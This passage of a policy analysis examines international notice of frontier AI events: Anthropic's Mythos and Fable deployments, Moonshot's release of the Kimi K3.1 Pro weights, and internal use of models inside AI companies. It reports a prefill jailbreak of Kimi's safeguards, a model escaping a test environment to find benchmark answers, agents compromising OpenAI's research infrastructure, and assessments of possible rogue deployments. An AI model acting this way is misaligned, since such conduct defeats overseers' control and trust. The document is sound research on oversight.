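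Other governments depended more on chance. After June 2, some could have asked companies in their own countries that had joined the partner program. Central banks had particular reason to worry, because banks run much of the software in which Mythos Preview was finding flaws. Anthropic named only one bank, JPMorganChase, among its launch partners, so a central bank outside the United States could not tell from the announcement whether any of its country's banks had access.

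In these cases governments received briefings or access from Anthropic itself, not from another state. A company may choose whom to tell for commercial reasons or because it already works with a particular testing body. Levi and colleagues describe the British institute's role as more institutionalized than anything in the American order, though it also relies on voluntary cooperation. A country without such an institute has less to offer a developer in return for early access.

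The executive order may also change Britain's position. It gives the US government access to a model before "other trusted partners" and does not mention foreign testers. If the UK institute counts as one of those partners, American agencies would test models before it does, whereas both countries tested Fable 5 in the weeks before launch. If the framework bars sharing with foreign governments, as Conner considers possible, the institute might have to wait for the public launch. Notice of the launch date would then matter more to Britain than it did in June, because British officials could no longer learn the date from their own testing.

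### What notice of each step would have achieved

If states had been required to notify each other when a company's staff began using a model, another state would have heard about Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The Vienna Document gives the same notice for a large military exercise, but the other state could have done little with it here. Anthropic had given staff only an early version and was still learning what the model could do, so a notice could have included little more than the fact that a strong new model existed. The US government would be reluctant to tell a rival even that. The secret lasted five weeks at most, because Fortune published its report in March. Governments that first read about Mythos there learned of the danger but had no official contact to ask about it. Unreleased models also do research inside companies, which raises separate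 problems.

Notice before April 7 would probably have been the most useful. People in every country use the operating systems and browsers in which the model had found flaws, and almost no patches existed yet. With two or three weeks' warning, a national cyber agency could have arranged for staff to handle a surge of urgent updates and told hospitals and utilities to expect them. If the notice had given only a date, neither the agency nor an attacker could have learned from it which programs had flaws.

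The expansion on June 2 shows a difficulty with using partner access as the trigger for notices. Anthropic's program grew from about 50 organizations to about 200, and the company planned to add more. If a government sent a notice for each new partner, recipients would soon lose interest. One notice for the first outside access, and perhaps another when access extends to a new group of countries, would cover most of what matters. The executive order issued the same day was not a deployment. Any foreign government could read it, but they would have wanted to see the classified threshold, which was not public.

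Nobody could have given advance notice of the June 12 withdrawal, since the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no warning. A message that evening could still have helped. Customers abroad suddenly lost a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A foreign government might have suspected a serious accident, or that the US government wanted to keep the model for its own use. The actual reason, a way around some filters, was much less alarming. Such a message would be more like an incident report than notice of a deployment, and an exception like the one for snap exercises would suit it.

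On June 26, American companies and agencies regained access to a model that Anthropic called the strongest in the world at cyber tasks, while foreign partners were still waiting. This may have looked worse from abroad, where a rival could easily read it as preparation for attacks. The US government could have told other states that the program was for defense, as Anthropic had said publicly since April. Those states could not have checked this, but they would have had an official statement to hold the government to.

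Other states would have gained little from being notified of the model's return on July 1. Anthropic announced the return a day ahead, and the model was the same one people had used in June, with a stricter filter.

The autumn versions raise the question of what counts as a new model. On September 1 Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic again described one underlying model with two sets of safeguards in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could now apply for Mythos. A foreign company therefore gets access to Mythos 5.2 only once Anthropic approves its application, and its government can't infer that date from the launch date,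 which marks only when applications could begin.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. A state worried about its networks would want to know about a gain of that size, and a rule requiring notice of each new version number would have covered it. But between the July return and version 5.1, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters so that they blocked fewer harmless requests. The same rule would have missed this update because the product kept its name, even though the update changed what every user of Fable 5 could ask about biology.

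### Is notice of a public launch worth sending?

The public launch on June 9 is the easiest of these events to define, but it may also need a notice the least. Once Fable 5 was on sale, anyone could read its price, its test scores and a description of its safeguards, so a diplomatic message with the same information would have been redundant.

The reply to this objection is that notice gives the recipient time before the launch, and what happened the week before Fable 5 went on sale supports this. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that offering Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require very strong safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. Seven days later it launched Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as robust enough for general release. American and British testers had been working on those safeguards for weeks, but a foreign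 official who closely followed the company's announcements would have expected a longer wait. Even a few days' notice would have corrected that expectation.

It is less certain how much other states could have done with those days. They could have briefed ministers and asked their own experts to be ready to test the filters, as the British had done, but they could not have repaired thousands of flaws in a week. Fable 5 also did not make those repairs much more urgent if its filters worked as intended, because the filters were meant to stop users from getting the hacking skills that security partners had been using since April.

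Such a notice would also have had few drawbacks. Anthropic was about to publish the information anyway, so a leak would only have told its competitors about the launch a few days early. Changes to launch plans would have been a greater nuisance. A notice sent on June 2 would have been correct on June 9 but out of date by the evening of June 12, so the sender would soon have had to send a second one.

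Late notice of this launch was also less risky because Anthropic could withdraw the model, and on June 12 it did so for every customer. But once an attacker has learned how to exploit a flaw that Mythos Preview found, the flaw has to be repaired, and switching off the model does not help. This is a reason to send the earlier notice, before the first outsiders get access.

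## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the publication of weights that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in June because customers used it through servers the company controlled. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, opened its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on October 23, 2026. It gave up the option of withdrawing the model on November 4, when it published the weights for anyone to download.

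Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available in the company's apps that day and promised the full weights "by Nov 4". TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the company then uploaded the files to Hugging Face. Some reports date both the app release and the upload a day later, probably because of the time difference with Beijing, so even the simplest notice should name a time zone.

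Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which it had launched in July, with much more computing power than K3 had received at that stage. The new model came close to the best closed models, whose weights stay with their developers. Moonshot reported that it scored 65.7% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%.

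### What Moonshot removed from training

The model steadily got better at breaking into software as Moonshot scaled up its training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

It then measured the effect with its own test. The model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a working copy of the program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It passes if it gets the program to run code of the model's choosing within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

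| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Removing the hacking data lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but the released version still scored almost 48 points higher than K3. A foreign official who heard only that Moonshot had removed the data would probably have guessed that the new model was less dangerous than K3.

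AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this aim because it trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those closed models run behind filters, and their developers can ban a user who attacks a hospital, so an equally skilled model is more useful to attackers if they can run it on their own machines.

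### Why nobody can take the weights back

Deleting the weights from Hugging Face would not remove the copies people had already made. Companies also have commercial reasons to distribute them. For example, a page on Dell's section of Hugging Face, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, offers K3 for one of Dell's servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the premise that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and looks for other points at which a government can still act.

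The size of the weights slows their spread somewhat. The full files take up about 5.6 terabytes and a compressed version about 1.4, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Hardly anyone could run even the compressed version at home, but a company, a university, an intelligence service or a criminal group that rents servers could.

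The developer also cannot repair copies that other people hold. On November 9, five days after the weights came out, the research organization FAR.AI published a way around the model's safeguards in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). When the researchers asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, it complied 0.3% of the time. When they began its answer for it with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. After Amazon's researchers got around Fable's filters in June, Anthropic added a new filter for every user. Moonshot can change its own service and publish a better version, but it cannot make people who already have the weights switch.

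Some problems also surface late. Constantin mentions that in August K3 escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Its weights had been due for publication days earlier.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that people can remove a model's built-in safeguards by training it further. How much training this takes depends on whether the developer taught the model to refuse or never taught it the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as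 models given safeguards after their initial training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had often failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

This is encouraging for Moonshot's general approach, but K3.1 Pro is a harder case. It has about 400 times as many parameters, and Moonshot removed the security data only from later stages of training, after the model could already solve a third of the hacking tasks. Somebody who wanted to restore the skill could build on that ability. The version that scored 90.5% gives a rough idea of what they might reach, although repeating Moonshot's training would take a great deal of computing power.

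A developer can test this before it publishes the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its model gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. A foreign government cannot run this experiment during a notice period unless the developer gives it access to the weights.

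### Twelve days in which others could prepare

Between October 23 and November 4, anyone could use K3.1 Pro, but nobody outside Moonshot had its weights. The company could still have changed the model, delayed publication or dropped the plan, so those twelve days could have served as a notice period.

Two governments had already used a similar gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American testing bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testing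 bodies concluded that K3 was well behind the strongest closed models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then.

So within a week, officials in two countries had a fairly good idea of what was coming, and the news was milder than the excitement around K3 might have suggested. They could test only the version that Moonshot hosted, and its setup allowed them to run only some of their tests. The results also didn't show what K3 might do if someone else retrained it.

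They did all this without any message from the Chinese government, since Moonshot's plans were public. An official notice could still have added a contact for questions or access for more thorough testing. It could also have given a firmer date. Moonshot promised the weights "by" November 4, so it could have published them on October 25 and kept its word. A government that wants twelve days to prepare needs to know the earliest date the weights might be published.

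Longer notice reveals more. Two weeks' notice would have been due on October 21, two days before the launch. A month's notice would have been due on October 5 and would have revealed to a rival a product that Moonshot did not announce for another 18 days. Twelve days' notice would have revealed nothing new, because Moonshot had already announced the product publicly.

As far as the launch record shows, no law required Moonshot to wait before publishing the weights, and a developer that publishes them on launch day leaves no gap. The simplest rule would therefore require notice to other states a set time before the weights become available, regardless of when the hosted product launches. The developer's government would first need to know about the planned release. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that find software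 flaws, according to AsiaOne. If the final rules cover published weights, Chinese officials may have to examine a model like K3.1 Pro before its developer uploads it, and they would then know the release date.

### What a foreign government could do with the time

With two weeks, a government's testers could try to get around the safeguards of the hosted version and tell the developer what worked. FAR.AI's method needed only a short text. If somebody had reported it to Moonshot in October, the company could have tried to train the weakness out before publishing the weights. That might not have stopped anyone willing to retrain the model, but it would have made misuse harder for everyone else.

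Cyber agencies could use the same two weeks to get existing fixes installed. Moonshot tested its model on flaws that others had already disclosed, and software makers have usually issued a fix by the time they disclose a flaw. A hospital that has not installed the fix is still in danger, so an agency that knows a strong hacking model will be free to download on November 4 has good reason to call that hospital in October. Defenders had a harder task with Mythos Preview in April, when most of the flaws had no fix yet.

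A government could also reserve enough computing power to run the weights itself on the first day. Its experts could then immediately retrain the model to see how dangerous it becomes, an experiment they could not do earlier.

A month's notice would allow time for fuller testing and for organizations that update their systems only on fixed dates. It would help most if there were also an agreement to share the weights with a few government testers before publication, so that they could retrain the model while the developer can still change its mind. Rivals are unlikely to agree to that soon, and each extra copy of the weights could also be stolen.

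Neither two weeks nor four is long enough to replace old software that nobody maintains. The problem is worse in biology, where the extra weeks would make no difference. In his July statement of Anthropic's position, chief executive Dario Amodei worried that capable models might let attackers quickly turn viruses into weapons, while a defense would take several years even in the best case. Notice also doesn't give other governments a veto, so a government that found something alarming could only ask the developer or the developer's government to wait.

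### Defining the event

A workable definition of publication might be that a developer makes the complete weights of a frontier model available for download to people it has not individually approved. This happens at a clear moment, when the files go up, and outsiders can check it without help from any government. A notice would include the developer, the model's name, the earliest publication date and a contact.

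The license should make no difference to whether weights count as published. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, shows that the company released the model under its own license, but a person who ignores the license has the same files as one who obeys it. A form that every visitor can click through should not count as approval. A developer that gives weights to a named partner under contract has not published them, though it has made a leak more likely. Theft of the weights would call for an incident notification, because the developer did not plan it.

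"Frontier model" is the harder half of the definition. Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, on December 1. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether Ergo qualifies. A rule based on size would be easier to apply, but it would ignore what a model can do. It would cover Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in late October, because the model has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web.

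Test scores are also hard to use as triggers. In the British and American tests, K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks. In Moonshot's test, which required the same kind of control, it succeeded a third of the time. Neither result is wrong, because the two tests used different software and gave the model different help. But a trigger such as "solves 30% of hacking tasks" would mean nothing unless the agreement named the test.

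Governments would also have to decide whether to send notice for every version of a model.

| Rule | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | A stranger's altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only models trained from scratch | Notice | No notice | No notice |
| All new weights from the original developer | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| All altered versions, whoever publishes them | Notice | Notice | Notice |

A notification rule limited to models trained from scratch would not cover K3.1 Pro, though it would have the advantage of applying rarely. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, which raised its score on Moonshot's hacking test from 33.3% to 81%. Under such a rule, a government would have received notice of K3 in July but not of K3.1 Pro in October, even though the second was the larger step.

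At the other extreme, the duty would reach people no government could supervise. Anyone who downloads a model can alter it and publish the result anonymously under another name. Suppose a student in Brazil retrains K3.1 Pro and uploads it to an American website. China's government has no way of knowing, Brazil's probably doesn't know either, and the student may not know what the new version can do. Even if all three sent perfect notices, most would describe trivial changes, such as translations and role-play characters.

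Hosting sites are better placed than governments to notice an altered version that many people download. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly urges policymakers to look to the firms that provide access to models. A site could report a popular and dangerous version to the authorities where the site operates. The version would already be public, so the report would resemble an incident notification.

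The middle rule seems best, with one addition. A company that spends heavily on retraining someone else's model, as Moonshot did on its own, counts as a developer, and its own government should give notice. Nobody would give notice of smaller alterations, so the original notice has to cover what others may turn the model into. It would be more useful if the developer also reported how the model performs after being deliberately trained for harm. Moonshot came close to doing this when it published the 90.5% figure.

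### The argument over open weights

K3 set off a public dispute in the United States in the summer of 2026. The Trump administration was considering measures against Chinese open-weight models, including sanctions on companies it suspected of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Techdirt (2026) attributes the letter to Nvidia, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, attributes it to Microsoft and counts 235 signatories.

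Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights with the open-source software that most of the internet now runs on. The signatories argue that open models keep prices down and free customers from depending on a single supplier. On safety, they write that outsiders may never detect a failure inside a closed model, whereas many researchers can examine an open one and develop safeguards for it.

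Amodei agreed with much of this and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed a ban, partly because criminals would ignore it. But he doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and wrote that this testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

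Anthropic publishes no weights and competes with companies that do, so its critics suspected a commercial motive. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), these critics included David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, who warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Techdirt similarly objects that small developers might not be able to afford mandatory testing. It also points to the history of open-source software, where openness has tended to get flaws fixed sooner. The comparison is weaker for weights, because software users are safer once they install a fix, but an attacker can keep using an old model after a safer version is released.

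Most of these objections concern bans and compulsory tests, which would burden developers much more than notice. To give notice, a company would spend an afternoon on a form stating a date it was about to announce anyway. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that they should not be exempt from rules to reduce risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya would have regulators focus on capability and risk rather than on openness alone. Both capability and openness matter for notice, because a weak model is harmless enough to publish without warning anyone, and a strong one that stays on its developer's servers can still be withdrawn.

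Developers of open models have a better reason to worry about what a government might do between a notice and the release. Publication cannot be undone, so anyone who wants to prevent it has to act beforehand, and they can learn from a notice how long they have. Willison thought the signatories' fear of restrictions was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5 in June. A company that had watched the US government pull a rival's product off the market in an evening might prefer to upload its weights first and inform the government afterward. The same fear could arise abroad if a foreign government responded to a notice by threatening sanctions.

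Just Security published a warning that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models without slowing China. A short notice period would hardly have that effect, but a long one that bound only some countries might. The strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese, so a rule that applied to every country would at first require more of China than of the United States. European law already imposes duties on some providers of open models.

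American developers might argue that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, holds that the amendment protects both what AI models produce and the choices companies make in training them. An essay in Lawfare goes further and treats language models themselves as pure speech, though it admits that the point is contestable. By contrast, Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

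If courts did treat weights as speech, requiring a license to publish them would be hardest to defend, because the government would be deciding in advance who may speak. A duty to report a release date should be easier to defend, because the developer can still publish what it likes. A developer could still object that the law forces it to disclose its plans and to keep silent until the notice period ends. Most of that objection would not apply if the company voluntarily told its government the date and the government passed it on.

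## Unreleased models at work inside AI companies

Foreign governments could learn the date of Moonshot's release from the company's blog, but they have no such source for a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic used Mythos Preview this way for six weeks before announcing it. AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, so internal use may affect other states well before any launch.

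### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI published its latest figures on November 18, in the second of two reports titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Its researchers hand tasks to agents, AI models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers.

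These percentages apply only to tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

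In the first report, *Research acceleration* (2026) of September 6, OpenAI compared the working time of agents and people. Until June, the agents together had worked fewer hours than the research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and by October the figure was 5.7 per researcher. An agent can run for hours and achieve nothing, so these numbers measure activity more than progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them, because research has other bottlenecks, such as computing power.

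Agents have also begun to contribute ideas. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how a company divides its computing power. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate is based partly on Claude's ratings of its own contribution. The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is an estimated success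 rate on selected tasks rather than a share of all research.

It is harder to say how much faster this makes research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. But such surveys may be weak evidence. In May, METR (2026), an independent organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects on their own work.

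METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined results instead of opinions, measuring how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks. They were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. This was not a controlled experiment, and the gain may be smaller in research with vaguer goals.

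For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, overlapping with the first three weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

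All of these figures come from American companies, so they give no idea of what China's government would have to report.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

A notice regime has to specify which models count. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts systems that a company makes available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues deliberately depart from this by counting any model that does "privileged tasks" inside an AI company, whether or not outsiders can use it. Privileged tasks are those that shape the company's AI research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research.

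The two definitions give different results for real deployments.

| Deployment in 2026 | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview from February 24, with staff only | Counts | Counts |
| Mythos Preview after April 7, with staff and about 50 partners | Does not count | Counts while staff use it for AI research |
| Codex, which OpenAI sells and also uses to debug training runs | Does not count | Counts |
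| An internal OpenAI model whose mathematical results the company published on October 6 | Counts | Counts only if it also does AI research |

Under the definition by Stix and colleagues, Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment on April 7, even if Anthropic's staff did the same work with it the next day. A company could avoid a notice rule based on this definition by giving one customer an account.

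The definition by Charnock and colleagues can miss an unreleased model that proves theorems or looks for flaws in other companies' software. They reply that a company with such a model will very likely use it for AI research too. That is plausible, but another government would be interested in a strong hacking model even if the company never used it for AI research. The definition also covers weak models, such as an old public model that grades a new model's answers, because that grading is a privileged task. A notice rule would therefore still need to specify frontier models.

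Neither definition covers use of a model by selected outsiders, such as the US institutions that regained access to Mythos 5 in June. A rule on partner access would have to cover that use.

The better definition depends on what the receiving state is worried about. If it fears a hidden capability, it needs to hear about models that only their developers can use, because it can buy and test released models itself. If it fears that progress is speeding up, it needs to know how much research AI does, and whether the same model is on sale hardly matters. Notice of an unreleased model can be tied to the day staff begin using it. But the companies that have published figures use AI for AI research every day, and Charnock and colleagues accept that there may be no natural moment to report it. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use changes significantly.

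### Measuring "large" use

A rule on internal use would need to set a minimum scale, because governments would not want a notice whenever a few engineers try out a new model.

One option is to measure the share of a company's computing power that goes to the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging this share over one month, counted in chip-hours or in the amount of text processed. A company that includes training in its total will report a smaller share for the same internal use. The share also doesn't show absolute use, since 5% of one company's computing power may be more than all of another's.

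A company can also move work between models quickly. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra models for security reasons. During the following week, Astra's computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2% in the work that OpenAI analyzed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These numbers imply that Astra's share fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI was not trying to avoid a limit, and the figures cover training, not staff use. But a company that wanted to stay below a limit could do the same by shifting work to a similar model with another name.

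Counting the staff who have access is easier because a company can take the number from its access list, but that number is not very informative now that one person can run many agents. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, a figure that includes agents started by other agents. A company that wanted to report a low number could count only the agents that people start, or keep its staff count low by having 50 engineers run agents for everyone else.

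The time a model works unsupervised is a better indicator of risk, since an agent that runs for two days can do a lot before anyone notices a mistake. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies state whether agents generally run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them. Companies could measure this from their logs as the time between human messages, but that would undercount unsupervised time if an engineer clicked "continue" every half hour without reading anything. OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks are classified by how long a person would need, and an agent may take more or less time. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

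The last candidate is the share of training code that AI writes. Stix and colleagues quote a March 2025 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. A trigger based on this share would be useful only while the share was still rising, because once AI writes nearly all the code, even a much stronger model can barely raise it.

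The count is also easy to distort. Epoch AI, a research institute, had three AI models estimate the working time behind thousands of code submissions. Each model saw one submission at a time and could not tell when code came from elsewhere, so Epoch AI removed six submissions that would have overstated the work. A company that wanted to look less automated could have people submit agents' code under their own names. Even an accurate count may be a poor measure of research. In a discussion of Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output, one commenter wrote that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

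Charnock and colleagues instead ask what proportion of changes to training code human experts review, and how they review them. Another state would learn more from this about whether people are still in control. But a company could keep the proportion high by having an expert glance at every change.

Sutyagin could estimate the size of Zapad from open sources, but nobody can count a company's agents from outside. Outside evaluators who work on site might be able to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and safeguards on site. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and wants them to monitor measurements such as the share of research done by Claude.

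### A review before staff use

Governments may find it easier to report a decision than a quantity. OpenAI, for example, requires a review before its staff can use a model that is still in research, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for each stage. During research, the company keeps models in isolated test environments. When staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and closely monitors what it does.

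Such a review produces a date, a written record and a person who gave approval. A government could promise to notify others within a set number of days after a company approves a frontier model for staff use, without having to define "large". Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview was a similar step, so the notice would have referred to February 24.

The main weakness is that each company writes its own review rules. A company could keep labelling a model as research while hundreds of people work with it, and much of the daily work at an AI company is research. A model may also improve greatly with further training after approval. A notice rule would therefore have to define staff use independently of the company's labels, for example as any work whose results the company keeps and builds on.

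A notice at this stage would also come too late for dangers that arise during research. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Incident notification would suit both events better because nobody planned them.

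OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. If that became a general rule, governments would have an earlier date to report to each other. But the notice would reveal when a company was training a model, which is more sensitive than revealing that its staff use one.

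### Whether to tell other states

Internal use is harder for other states to see than any of the events considered so far. A launch eventually becomes public, but Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of AI systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. A company that could automate its researchers' work might gain more by keeping the model than by selling it. Other governments would then never hear of the model if they were told only about launches.

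Foreign governments might also misjudge how much time they have. If Anthropic's last big improvement took a year, they might expect the next one to take about as long. At METR's rate of 1.9 times the historical pace, it would take a little over six months. METR measured clearly defined tasks, so the real difference could be smaller. But governments plan budgets and defenses over years, so they would want to know about even a modest change.

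Some of this information is already public. Officials in Beijing and Washington can both read OpenAI's 46% figure. But the companies chose what to publish, and their figures cover research as a whole. They do not show whether a company has a model much stronger than its products. Charnock and colleagues include a broad answer to that question among their four highest-priority disclosures, and for another state it may well be the most important of the four.

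Disclosing internal use could also do the most harm, because a rival could learn from it how far behind it is. Companies guard such information even from each other. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". By contrast, METR said of its four-company report on rogue agents that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Companies seem more willing to let outsiders discuss how their models might misbehave than how much the models speed up their research.

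A notice may also alert spies to weights worth stealing. Stix and colleagues note that internal systems may have different safeguards from systems available to outsiders, so their weights may be more dangerous in a thief's hands than those of a released product.

A notice might also provoke rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one company visibly moves computing power to internal research, others may feel compelled to do the same. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead in automating research can pull further ahead. A government that believes this is unlikely to stay calm when it learns that a rival country's company has started automating research.

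A notice can reassure or alarm the government that receives it, depending on what that government already believed. News that a foreign company's AI agents still fail at half of the tasks lasting two to four hours would reassure a government that suspected the company had fully automated its research, but alarm one that thought the company used AI only as a writing aid. The sender can only guess at what the recipient believes, so it cannot be sure which effect its message will have. The recipient may also not believe the message. Charnock and colleagues think that companies have little incentive to mislead regulators, because regulators can hold their written reports against them later, but a government has more reason to mislead a rival and less to fear from being caught.

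A recent exchange suggests that rivals may share sensitive data if each side gives something. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how his company's pretraining loss had changed over time. Companies rarely disclose this loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On December 4 Anthropic published its own curve "in kind" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But both companies are in the same country, and neither had to reveal what its latest unreleased model could do.

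### Delay, rounded figures and confidential reports

Charnock and colleagues believe that companies can manage most of the risks of disclosure. They suggest publishing some information after a delay, giving broad or normalized figures, and sending sensitive details privately to regulators or trusted outsiders. They designed these remedies for a company dealing with its own regulators and the public, and the risks are harder to manage when the information goes to a rival government.

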